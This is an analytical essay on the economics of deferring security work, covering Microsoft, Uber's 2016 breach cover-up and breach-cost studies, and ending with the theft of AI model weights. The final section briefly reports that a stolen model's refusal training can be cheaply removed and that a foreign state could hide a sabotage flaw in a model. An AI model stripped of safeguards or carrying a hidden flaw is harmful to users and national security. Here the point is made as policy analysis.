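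It is hard to show that vulnerabilities fell as a result. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) reports that Microsoft issued 100 security bulletins in 2000, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002. The drop came before the halt, and the number rose in the year of the halt. But bulletins are a poor measure, because Microsoft decided what to publish and because engineers who search old code find more flaws while they make it safer. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned in the month of the memo that progress on trustworthiness would be harder to measure than progress on speed or features.

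Better evidence comes from people who tried to break into Windows or defend it. Ten years after the memo, security experts inside and outside Microsoft said in Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* that the company had made Windows much harder to compromise. BetaNews' *Windows XP was two products worth of development* (2011) reports that a later update, Service Pack 2, changed so much inside Windows XP that many people at Microsoft wanted to call it a new version. Microsoft also created the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security steps its teams must follow from a product's design to its release.

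When a vendor fixes its product after release, customers bear part of the work and risk. Even a good patch protects only those who install it. The Slammer worm of 2003 infected tens of thousands of machines within minutes, although Microsoft had released a patch months earlier. Customers had some reason to hesitate over installing patches, since a June 2001 security update had caused email servers to fail.

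### A warning during the cloud race

Satya Nadella became Microsoft's chief executive in 2014 and staked the company's future on Azure, its cloud computing business, which was then far behind Amazon's. In June 2024, ProPublica published an investigation into a security warning that conflicted with the effort to catch up with Amazon.

In 2016, Andrew Harris, a Microsoft security specialist, was investigating a break-in at a large technology company when he found a weakness in AD FS, a Microsoft product that let people sign in once and then reach nearly every program they used at work. AD FS confirmed users' identities by issuing signed digital tokens. An intruder who had broken into an organization's own servers could copy the signing key, forge tokens for any employee and enter the organization's cloud accounts, leaving almost no trace.

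A lasting fix would take time, so Harris proposed telling customers to turn off the single sign-on feature in the meantime. By his account, a product manager agreed that the problem was serious but objected that a public warning would tip off attackers. Turning off the feature would also have disrupted sign-ins for federal employees, who had to use smart cards, just as Microsoft was seeking a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract. And it would have removed an advantage over Okta, a rival whose users had to sign in twice. Harris recalled that the manager called the refusal a business decision.

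Harris's supervisor at the time, Nick DiCola, explained the thinking much as Anderson would have, saying that a company that loses a new market finds it very hard to win back because customers tend to stay with the product they first bought. Pay and promotion also favored new features over security. A former member of Microsoft's security response team told ProPublica that releasing a new Azure feature could earn an engineer a promotion, while fixing a batch of security bugs would not.

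The case for waiting weakened over time. In 2017 the security firm CyberArk published a working demonstration of the attack, and in 2019 researchers at another firm, Mandiant, released tools for carrying it out. A firm that delays to learn more should reconsider when it learns that attacks have become easier, but by Harris's account Microsoft reaffirmed its decision. He left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke that Russian hackers had breached US agencies, many of them through software from the company SolarWinds. The hackers had used the AD FS weakness to steal data, including from the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off single sign-on. It began offering the lasting alternative in 2022, about five years after the product manager had told Harris it was planned.

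Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that several reviews had supported its assessment, that the assessment matched the industry consensus, and that it weighs disruption to customers against how easily attackers could exploit a flaw. Some evidence supports this position. When CyberArk described the weakness to a private group of about ten security researchers, most of them saw little reason to worry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also told Congress that the hackers had used the technique in only 15 percent of the 60 cases the company had identified by then. The account of the internal conversations comes mainly from Harris, who now works for a competitor, though three former colleagues remembered him describing the conversations at the time.

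### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators tied to the Chinese government broke into email accounts at 22 organizations. Their victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The main source on the attack is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that studied major cyberattacks, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

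The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for its consumer accounts. Cloud companies replace, or "rotate", such keys so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for its business customers but not yet for its consumer system, which it had designed more than 20 years earlier, although it intended to. Staff replaced the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, until 2021, when the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage and Microsoft stopped replacing the keys altogether. It also had no automatic alert for old keys, so the 2016 key, which it had meant to retire in March 2021, still worked in 2023.

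That key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But some customers had asked for a single place to look up the signing keys for both systems, and Microsoft provided one without properly updating the software that told the two kinds of key apart. The consumer key could then open business and government mailboxes too.

A team might understandably stop replacing keys after an outage, because customers notice an outage within minutes, while an old key seems harmless until somebody steals it, and perhaps even then. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected this theft, using an alert it had built on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive license. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key.

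The Board blamed a corporate culture that gave security investment and risk management too low a priority, and noted that competitors had controls Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had reworked its identity system after hackers broke into the company in 2009. Google's response matches the strategy in Böhme and Moore's model, where a firm closes a route once an attacker has used it. Microsoft could have learned from Google's loss before suffering its own, especially since researchers link the same group to both attacks.

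The Board quoted Gates's 2002 memo and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from it. It recommended that the company consider prioritizing security over feature development until it had made substantial improvements. Smith told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

The Board had access to Microsoft's staff and written answers, so it was well placed to establish which work the company had put off. But it judged those decisions by what was at stake for Microsoft's customers and for national security. It did not examine whether they had been profitable, so they may still have served Microsoft's own interests quite well.

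### The second repair

Microsoft (2023) announced its repair program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the Board was still working on its report. Two months later, it disclosed that a different group, which the US government links to Russian intelligence, had broken into its corporate email. After the report came out, Nadella told employees to choose security over any competing priority, much as Gates had done 22 years earlier.

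Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) put the effort so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 years of work, compared with roughly 1,400 for the 2002 halt. At the 2002 rate of $70,000 a year, it would have cost about $2.2 billion, and engineers' pay has risen since then.

These are Microsoft's own figures, and some of that work might have happened anyway. In *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, Thurrott rejected the company's claim to be running the largest security engineering effort in history, because this time it had not stopped developing its main products. Outsiders can at least easily verify a halt in development.

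Microsoft also changed the incentives that former employees had described to ProPublica. Every employee's performance review now includes security, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*. In May 2024 the company said it would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on its security plans. How much this changes their decisions depends on how much money is at stake and who judges the progress.

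Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the fourth in the series, lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are close and twelve with significant progress. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) counted 28 objectives in April 2025. If the list has not changed, Microsoft had fully met about one objective in nine after more than two and a half years. No outside body has to confirm these results, and meeting an objective does not show that successful attacks have fallen.

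### Does delay multiply the cost of repair?

The second repair took over twenty times as much labor as the halt of 2002, but delay may not explain the whole increase. Microsoft had grown enormously by then, and it ran cloud services for governments whose data foreign spies wanted to read. To isolate the effect of delay, researchers have to compare similar problems that engineers fixed after different delays.

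The usual evidence that late fixes cost more is a set of steep curves associated with the software engineer Barry Boehm, whose 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* showed the cost of correcting an error rising about a hundredfold over the course of a large project. The estimates that Heitzenrater and colleagues reproduced have a similar shape. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the data behind such curves and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work, which drew on projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s. The original data points were never public. One later report cited nine sources as studies of the effect, but they found that only Boehm's book used real project data and that four of the others were fictitious examples.

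They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The engineers had logged their time by the minute and recorded the stages at which each error arose and was removed. The table gives the median minutes per fix.

| Where the error arose | Fixed in the first review | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
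| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Later fixes often took somewhat longer, though never close to a hundred times as long, and the times varied so much that only one difference was statistically significant. In that case, errors from the planning stage took three times as long to fix in an early round of testing as in the first review.

The result weakens the case for a general law, but its limits matter here. The median project lasted only 61 days, and the data stop before release, so the study offers little evidence about a flaw that a firm leaves in a live product for five years. Every team also used the same disciplined process, with frequent reviews, which a hurried startup probably would not. Menzies and colleagues partly answer this by noting that the older studies found steep increases even before release. They also accept that the effect may persist in very large or complex systems, where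 early architectural decisions can be too expensive to change.

Microsoft's record fits that distinction between single bugs and basic design. The company disabled the stolen key within eight days of the State Department's alert on June 16, 2023. By July 3 it had also fixed the flaw that let consumer keys open business mailboxes and replaced its other signing keys. These fixes don't seem to have become much harder with age. AD FS, by contrast, became harder to change with each new customer who relied on its design. Customers had built their daily routines around single sign-on, and the federal government had built its smart-card logins around it.

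In the earlier calculation, the repair cost rose by 50 percent over a year's delay, so the startup did better to do its $1 million job now. If the cost does not rise at all, waiting costs about $0.83 million, including the expected loss from a breach, and delay is cheaper unless the chance of a breach during the year exceeds about 14 percent. A founder deciding whether to put off an isolated fix should therefore think mostly about breach risk, but if other programs will depend on the design, what matters most is how many of them there will be in a year.

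Statistics from security vendors cannot replace this kind of evidence. Companies such as Veracode count old, unfixed flaws in the software they scan, but they also sell products for finding and fixing flaws, and their customers may not be typical. Even an accurate count of old flaws would not show whether fixing them had become more expensive.

### Whether deferral paid

Deferring security investment probably benefited Microsoft financially, counting only its own losses. The halt cost $100 million, a small amount for a company that already dominated desktop computing. During its second round of deferral, Microsoft won a share of the Pentagon's cloud business despite the SolarWinds attack, and its share price rose 106 percent between December 2020 and June 2024. It also earned money from some of the gaps. The log that exposed the 2023 theft came with a premium license, and after SolarWinds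 the company sold a way to detect the AD FS attack in a paid add-on. Government agencies and the people whose emails the hackers read bore much of the damage.

None of this proves that Microsoft had to defer security work to win. Its share price rose mainly because of Azure and AI products, and it might have risen as much if Microsoft had fixed AD FS in 2017. Amazon was well ahead in the cloud market and, according to the Board, had a sign-in system that did not depend on the kind of token the hackers forged. Being careful is easier for a market leader, but Amazon's example at least shows that better security and commercial success were compatible.

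Microsoft's survival is also not evidence that deferral is a good bet for other firms. Suppose 100 firms ship early and two come to dominate their markets, while ten firms secure their products first and one comes to dominate. Two of the three winners deferred, but a firm that deferred had only a 2 percent chance of winning, compared with 10 percent for a firm that secured its product first. Someone who studied only the winners could wrongly conclude that deferral improves a firm's chances. Firms that shipped early and then closed after a breach, or never found customers, rarely get a government review or publish progress reports.

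Microsoft could also repair its security late because it already dominated its market. It had the profits to pay thousands of engineers for work that brought in no new sales, and its customers would have found it expensive to leave. A startup that defers security without these advantages may not get the chance to fix it later.

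## Uber's breaches and what a breach costs the firm

Unlike Microsoft, Uber was still a startup when it put off the security work it later got into trouble for neglecting. Founded in 2009, the company matches passengers with drivers through a phone app. More drivers mean shorter waits, which attract more passengers, so Uber competed in the kind of market where Anderson expected firms to ship first. Uber (2019) reported in its IPO prospectus that it completed its billionth trip in March 2016, five years after launch, and its two billionth seven months later, in October. That month, intruders began copying its customer records for the second time.

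### A key on a public website

Uber kept copies of its databases in storage rented from Amazon, which engineers and programs opened with an access key, a kind of long password that software can send automatically. Until about September 2014, Uber let them all use a single key with full control over all the data, according to *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, a 2018 complaint in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused Uber of deceiving customers about its security. Uber was in much the same position as the startup with six engineers, except that by the end of 2014 it had more than 160,000 active drivers.

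In May 2014 an intruder opened a file of Uber drivers' records using a key that an Uber engineer had posted on GitHub, a website where developers share code. The file held more than 100,000 names with driver's license numbers, 215 with bank account numbers and 84 with Social Security numbers, all unencrypted. Uber discovered the breach in September. It notified 48,949 drivers in February 2015, but it had undercounted the drivers affected and did not notify about 60,000 others until the summer of 2016.

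The FTC listed the safeguards that Uber lacked and roughly when each gap ended:

| Missing safeguard | Missing until |
|---|---|
| Separate keys for engineers and programs | September 2014 |
| Access limited by job | September 2014 |
| Security training and a written security program | September 2014 |
| Second login step for individual accounts | September 2015 |
| Second login step for programs' accounts | at least November 2016 |
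| Encryption of all sensitive personal data | at least November 2016 |

Uber closed several of these gaps in the month it discovered the breach. In April 2015 it hired its first chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor. A firm in Böhme and Moore's model also reacts to an attack, but it fully blocks the route the attacker used. Uber introduced separate keys, but its engineers still wrote keys into their code, where anyone who could read the code could copy them.

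Uber was also inconsistent in monitoring its employees' access to customer data. In November 2014, after news reports about an internal tool called "God View" that displayed riders' personal information, it announced that specialists were monitoring this access. The FTC alleged that the monitoring system could not handle Uber's thousands of workers. For about six months from August 2015, Uber monitored access only to the accounts of prominent insiders, such as its executives, unless an employee reported a colleague.

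Riders, like the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market, could not check how well Uber protected their data. When customers hesitated to send personal information, Uber's support staff assured some of them that the company encrypted it to "the highest security standards available".

### The second breach and the cover-up

The two intruders of 2016 said they had tried passwords stolen from other companies. Uber's engineers used their personal GitHub accounts to reach its private code, and Uber did not ban reused passwords or require a second login step. The intruders found another Amazon key in the code, and between October 13 and November 15 they downloaded 16 files. The files held the names and email addresses of about 25.6 million US riders and drivers, phone numbers for 22.1 million and driver's license numbers for 607,000. Worldwide, the theft affected 57 million people.

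Uber's security team kept a log of its response, which is a rare first-hand record of security debt. The FBI agent Scussel (2020), in *Criminal Complaint*, quoted an entry in which the team wrote that nobody had replaced the stolen key since its creation in 2013 and that none of the people involved still worked there. Uber had meant to replace its keys, the team wrote, "but there are thousands of tasks".

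Uber made the repairs quickly. In its July 2022 *Non-Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Uber admitted the main facts and prosecutors agreed not to charge the company. According to the agreement, Uber's security team shut the intruders out within hours of hearing from them. It also reset passwords, added a second login step for GitHub and replaced the keys. As with Microsoft's stolen signing key, delay mattered mainly because it risked a breach, and Uber had known since 2014 that intruders looked for keys in code.

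On November 4, 2016, Sullivan testified under oath to the FTC, which was investigating the 2014 breach. Ten days later, he learned of the new theft from an email sent by one of the intruders, who soon asked for a six-figure payment.

Uber paid the intruders $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty program, which rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws. Scussel noted that the program had a nominal limit of $10,000 and that its rules excluded people who copied user data. The intruders also signed an agreement to stay silent that falsely stated they had taken no data. Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, knew about the theft, but the lawyers dealing with the FTC did not.

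In April 2017 Uber's lawyers asked the FTC to close its investigation, arguing that the agency should not apply current standards to what Uber had done "back when the company was much smaller". That is a reasonable defense of a young firm's security debt, but five months earlier, when Uber was no longer small, it had lost far more records through a similar mistake.

Uber appointed a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, later that year. According to *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), Sullivan told him about the incident but falsely claimed that the intruders had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and, on November 21, 2017, disclosed the breach, a year and a week after Uber had learned of it.

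In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony, in this case the intruders' hack. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. On appeal, Sullivan argued that Uber's agreement with the intruders had authorized their access after the fact. McKeown, writing for the appeals court, rejected this and his other arguments in March 2025. The appeals court declined to rehear the case that November, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it on June 29, 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026).

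Sullivan's convictions were both for the cover-up. Prosecutors did not charge him over the old key or the unencrypted files, so the case gives security chiefs a strong personal reason to report a breach but a much weaker one to prevent it.

### What Uber paid

In September 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Statista's *Uber's Operating Losses Piled Up to $12 Billion Since 2014* puts Uber's 2018 revenue at $11.3 billion and its gross bookings, the total customers paid for rides and meals, at $49.8 billion. At its May 2019 offering price of $45 a share, Uber was worth about $75 billion, or about $82 billion counting stock promised to employees and others.

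| Comparison | Size | What $148 million amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| People affected worldwide | 57 million | $2.60 each |
| US riders and drivers affected | 25.6 million | $5.78 each |
| Driver's license numbers taken | 607,000 | $244 each |
| Uber's revenue in 2015 | over $1.5 billion | just under 10% |
| Uber's revenue in 2018 | $11.3 billion | 1.3%, or about five days |
| Gross bookings in 2018 | $49.8 billion | 0.3%, or about 26 hours |
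| Value at the 2019 offering | $75 to $82 billion | 0.2% |

The $148 million settlement was only 1.4 times the $106 million that Uber paid its banks for selling the shares. Uber would have found it far harder to pay a few years earlier, since $148 million was nearly 10% of its revenue in 2015 but about 1.3% when it settled. A fast-growing firm can gain from paying later, even apart from the time value of money, because it may by then be able to afford a loss that would once have threatened it.

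British, Dutch and French regulators also fined Uber a total of about $1.6 million. Somerville (2018), in *Uber Settles with States for $148M Over Failure to Disclose Data Breach*, reported that riders, drivers and the cities of Chicago and Los Angeles were still suing the company. The FTC did not fine Uber but required outside assessments of its privacy controls every two years for 20 years. Even if these costs and legal fees had together equaled the settlement, they and the settlement would have totaled only 2.6 percent of one year's revenue.

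There was no obvious exodus of customers, which could have cost Uber more than all of this. Gross bookings grew by 45 percent in 2018, the first full year after the disclosure. They might have grown faster without it, though Uber also had several other scandals in 2017.

The states' case rested largely on Uber's failure to report the breach, so much of the $148 million was a penalty for that failure, and the theft alone might have cost the company less. In January 2016, New York's attorney general had fined Uber just $20,000 for reporting the 2014 breach late.

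### What drivers and riders lost

A thief with a driver's name and license number has some of the information needed to open accounts in that person's name. An email address or phone number is less dangerous alone, but it helps a scammer pose as Uber. Victims may lose money or spend hours dealing with banks, and none of these losses appear in Uber's financial statements.

Uber's settlement money went to the states rather than directly to the people affected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber to pay $148 million in settlement over 2016 data breach* (2018). Massachusetts received $7.1 million and put $6.5 million of it into its general fund, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement With Uber* (2018). Some states paid drivers. Washington's attorney general, for example, set aside about $170 for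 each affected driver in the state.

The victims' losses are hard to estimate because fraud may come years after a theft, and a driver whose license number also leaked from a car dealer can't tell which leak led to the fraud. If the breach raised each driver's chance of identity fraud by one percentage point and an average case cost the victim $1,000, the 607,000 drivers would lose about $6 million in total. If it raised the chance by five points and an average case cost $5,000, they would lose about $150 million, slightly more than the whole settlement. Either pair of assumptions could be right, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

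The true loss may even have been close to zero. When Khosrowshahi disclosed the breach, he said that Uber had seen no evidence of fraud or misuse, and the intruders had agreed to delete the data. But Uber could not reliably confirm that they had kept no copy, and it might not have heard about a fraud against one of its drivers.

### When hiding a breach pays

A state official quoted in Fox Business' *Uber to pay $148M settlement to 50 states for 2016 data breach* pointed out that people who know about a theft can monitor their credit records or freeze them, which stops most lenders from opening new accounts. Uber didn't tell its drivers for a year, so they had no chance to take these steps. If the intruders really did delete the data, the $100,000 payment protected the drivers, but keeping the theft secret afterwards could only protect Uber and its managers.

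A firm that considers only its private loss would compare the price of disclosure with the price of hiding. Let *D* be what prompt disclosure would cost it, *h* the payment to the intruders, *q* the chance that the truth comes out anyway, and *P* the cost if it does. Hiding is cheaper when

*h + qP < D*

Hiding the breach cost Uber $0.1 million (*h*), and its discovery cost at least $148 million (*P*). Nobody outside the company knows what prompt disclosure would have cost. If it would have cost $30 million, hiding was the cheaper choice as long as the chance of discovery was below about 20 percent. At $10 million, that chance had to be below 7 percent.

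Hiding the breach was probably a bad bet for Uber, unlike much of the security deferral that led to it. The secret depended on a whole response team, two criminals and a series of false documents, so it probably had a poor chance of surviving. It lasted until the chief executive changed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber's Former Security Chief Convicted of 2016 Data Breach Cover-Up* (2022), Jake Moore of the security company ESET said that companies used to cover up breaches because they believed this would hurt the business less.

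The people who choose to hide a breach may also be protecting themselves. A witness told the FBI that Sullivan could not believe his team had let another breach happen. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Uber CSO Faces New Charge for 2016 Breach*, prosecutors alleged that he hid it "to enrich his company". That claim accompanied wire fraud charges, which were not part of his conviction. Fear for his own reputation would also explain hiding the breach.

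### Reading a breach in the share price

One expensive breach is weak evidence of what breaches usually cost. Economists often estimate the cost from share prices, using a method called an event study. The method assumes that investors who learn of a breach will push the company's market value down by roughly the amount they expect it to lose.

The researcher uses several months of past prices to work out how a company's shares normally move with the market. Suppose they usually move 1.2 times as much. If the market rises 0.5 percent on the day the company announces a breach, its shares should rise 0.6 percent. If they fall 0.4 percent instead, the "abnormal return" is the difference between the actual and expected returns, or −1.0 percent. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $100 million. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a few days and averages the totals across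 many companies.

Averaging across companies matters because share prices move for many reasons. If a typical share moves by 2 percent a day on unrelated news, a breach that lowers the price by half a percent is impossible to detect in one company. Across 79 companies, the noise in the average falls to about 0.2 percent, so the effect becomes visible.

*Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) studied 79 incidents in which a company had exposed personal data, whether through hacking, a lost laptop or careless handling. Share prices fell by about 0.6 percent more than expected over the day of the announcement and the day after. Over longer periods the drop was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Investors may have overreacted at first, but each extra day also adds noise, so this does not show that share prices recovered.

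*Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya et al., 2021) examines attacks on listed US companies between 2005 and 2017. It compares share prices over the three days around each announcement, then follows the companies' accounts. When attackers took customers' financial information, such as Social Security or card numbers, shareholders lost around 1 percent on average, and sales growth at large firms later slowed by about three percentage points. Other attacks had no clear effect on share prices. Shareholders' losses were much larger than the companies' direct costs, which suggests that investors also expected lost customers or further attacks.

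Most of the data Uber lost in 2016 was email addresses and phone numbers, so on this evidence a listed company in its place might have seen little reaction in its share price. But even a 1% fall from Uber's value at its share offering would have cost shareholders about $800 million, more than five times the settlement.

### Adding up the bills

In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents*, Romanosky (2016) measured what firms paid, using a commercial database of about 12,000 incidents between 2004 and 2015. The database drew mostly on public sources such as news reports and court cases, and only about 900 incidents had usable cost figures. A typical incident cost less than $200,000, or about 0.4 percent of the firm's annual revenue, which he thought was roughly what such a firm spent each year on information security. He concluded that most firms may have little financial reason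 to invest much more in security.

Uber's settlement was roughly 870 times the $170,000 median cost of a data breach, but as a share of revenue it was only about three times the typical cost. Costs rise more slowly than the number of stolen records. In Romanosky's analysis, a breach with ten times as many records cost only about twice as much, which helps explain how Uber could settle for $2.60 a person.

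More recent work suggests that costs have risen, especially the largest ones. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 found that most firms reported direct losses of around $0.5 million per incident, but that the risk of losses of $2.5 billion or more had grown. The Cyentia Institute (2025), a research firm, estimated in its *Information Risk Insights Study* that the median loss had risen from $190,000 to almost $3 million over about 15 years. The two sources disagree on the typical loss, and both rely on incidents with published losses. Some of the apparent rise may come from changes in reporting if the press and courts now give more attention to expensive attacks.

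### Losses the data leave out

An event study can only include breaches that investors hear about. Many thefts of customer records become public because US laws require companies to report stolen personal data, but a company that loses a product design often has no such duty and may say nothing.

Breaches that never become public are probably worse than those that do. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. In the month of discovery, share values fell by about 0.7 percent for the disclosed attacks and 3.6 percent for the withheld ones. Some of the larger drop may be a punishment for hiding the attack, but the researchers thought it more likely that managers hide the most severe attacks. If so, estimates of the average loss based on voluntary disclosure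 are too low.

Private companies, including nearly all startups, have no daily share price to study, and Uber was still private in 2017. About a week after it disclosed the breach, a group of investors led by SoftBank offered to buy existing shares at roughly 30 percent below Uber's previous valuation. But Uber had also just gone through a year of scandals, changed its chief executive and lost its London license, so this one price isn't enough to determine how much of the discount, if any, was due to the breach.

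Long-run effects are even harder to detect. A share price that moves 2 percent a day will typically drift about 32 percent in a year for reasons unrelated to a breach. To detect a lasting loss of 1 percent, a researcher would need data on around 4,000 breaches. A company could therefore lose customers slowly for years without any event study of ordinary size detecting the damage.

Even a perfect event study would measure only the private loss.

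### The firms that lost heavily

Equifax, a credit-reporting company, disclosed in September 2017 that hackers had taken the records of about 147 million Americans, including their Social Security numbers. Its shares fell by about a third in just over a week and took about two years to recover. By 2019 the breach had cost the company around $1.4 billion, over 40 percent of its 2017 revenue. Equifax sells information about people's finances, so the breach involved the data its business depended on, whereas Uber's business depended on having a car near the customer.

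Yahoo learned in 2014 that hackers had stolen user data but did not tell the public until 2016, while Verizon was buying its main business. Verizon cut the price by $350 million, or about 7 percent. US regulators later fined what remained of Yahoo $35 million for misleading investors. A buyer inspects a company more closely than its customers can, so a hidden breach is particularly risky for a startup that hopes to sell itself.

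Some firms do not survive a breach. Code Spaces, a small company that stored other developers' code, closed in June 2014 after an attacker reached its Amazon control panel and deleted most of its data and backups. A month earlier, the intruder at Uber had held a key that gave him full control over everything in Uber's Amazon storage. Uber's first breach cost the firm little partly because he chose only to copy a file.

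### Why industry averages are higher

The most widely quoted figures come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach* reports. The 2018 edition, by the research firm Ponemon Institute, put the average cost of a breach at $3.86 million, and the 2025 edition put it at $4.44 million. Both figures are more than twenty times the typical cost Romanosky found.

Most of the gap between the academic and industry estimates comes from comparing a median with a mean. The median data breach in Romanosky's study cost $170,000, but the mean was almost $6 million because a few enormous losses pulled it up. IBM also reports means, and Romanosky's mean is as high as IBM's.

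The samples and methods differ too. Ponemon's researchers interview people at several hundred breached companies that agree to take part, and they exclude the smallest breaches. They include estimates of staff time and lost customers, which rarely appear in the public records Romanosky used, so his figures may be too low. IBM's figures depend on managers' guesses about customers who might have left anyway. IBM also sells security services, so it benefits when breaches look expensive.

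The reports are most misleading when readers multiply the cost per record by the number of records in a breach. At the 2018 report's figure of $148 per record, Uber's breach of 57 million records would have cost $8.4 billion, more than the company raised in its share offering. The same report warned against this calculation and separately estimated that a breach of 50 million records would cost about $350 million, or $7 per record.

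For a firm deciding how much to spend on security, the mean loss is a better starting point than the median because it accounts for rare disasters. But a small firm can't lose more than it has. Suppose that out of 100 breaches, 99 do $0.2 million of damage each and one does $500 million. The median is $0.2 million and the mean is about $5.2 million. A startup worth $20 million would lose at most $20 million, so its average loss is only about $0.4 million. The startup could reasonably plan around that figure, which would leave its customers and creditors exposed to the other $480 million.

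## What a lab and others lose when model weights are stolen

The records that intruders copied from Uber mattered more to its drivers and riders than to Uber. A company that trains AI models also holds a very valuable file of its own, containing a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models whose developers keep the weights private cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A frontier AI lab, whose models are among the most capable in existence, should therefore guard its weights much more carefully than Uber guarded driver's license numbers.

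*CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising how a model is laid out in a chip's memory, argues that the trained model is the entire product for many providers. A competitor who stole the weights could therefore sell the same service at almost no extra cost and wipe out the provider's advantage. If that were true of frontier labs, a lab's own loss from a theft would be close to the value of the whole company, and labs would need no outside pressure to prevent one.

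### What the lab loses

A lab whose model weights are copied still has the originals, so it can keep running and selling the model and train the next one. Code Spaces, by contrast, had to close after an attacker deleted its customers' code. The lab loses money only if the copy takes away customers, or if news of the theft drives away customers, investors or governments.

How soon a better model arrives limits how many customers a lab can lose to a theft. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, observed in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. Free alternatives are not far behind. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights for anyone to download, estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders when it was released in April 2026, according to Transformer's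 *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Suppose a model will earn its lab $4 billion in profit before a better one replaces it. A theft that ended all sales on the first day would cost the lab at most $4 billion in profit from that model, and a later theft would cost less.

The thief also has to pay for the computing power to run the model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argued that if labs stopped spending more on training and instead let models compute for longer on each question, running a stolen model at scale would cost far more than the training the thief had avoided. The cost of training a model of a given ability also falls about fourfold each year, so weights that would save a thief $400 million today would save only $100 million if stolen a year later. The argument is weaker if training budgets keep growing, because each new set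 of weights is then worth more to steal.

A shortage of chips can give a company more reason to steal a model, even though it limits how much the company can use it. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, in comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, said he needed 200,000 of a certain Huawei chip to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. A company in that position would struggle to serve a stolen model to millions of customers, but it would gain a great deal by not having to train its own.

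A lab might also never learn that its weights had been stolen. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that most attacks by states go undetected. His evidence was that most of the targets listed in leaked US National Security Agency records never appeared in public reports of breaches. Some of those victims may have noticed and kept quiet, but a lab loses no customers over a theft that stays secret, whether or not the lab knows about it. Brundage points out that such a theft could harm users and national security while the company pays nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Perhaps every attempt had failed, or nobody had detected or reported the successful ones.

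An intelligence agency may be the thief that governments fear most, but its theft may do the least damage to the lab's finances. A criminal selling cheap access to a stolen model would compete for the lab's customers, while an agency using the model to break into computers would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND research organization's study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), makes a similar point about sabotage in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, where he says that a flaw hidden in an American model by a foreign state for use in wartime would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime.

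For now, a theft could be expensive for a lab without coming close to putting it out of business. The lab's private loss could grow if models begin to do AI research themselves. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect labs at that stage to get more of a model's value from using it internally than from selling access to it. A competitor who stole such a model could use it to build the next one, so the theft would still hurt the lab after the stolen version was out of date.

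### What everyone else loses

Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor customers for misuse. A thief running a copy on private computers escapes the monitoring and can train the refusals away. Ladish said his research group removed them from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on lab security, argued in *Security* (2025) that losing these safeguards would be much more damaging than losing the intellectual property.

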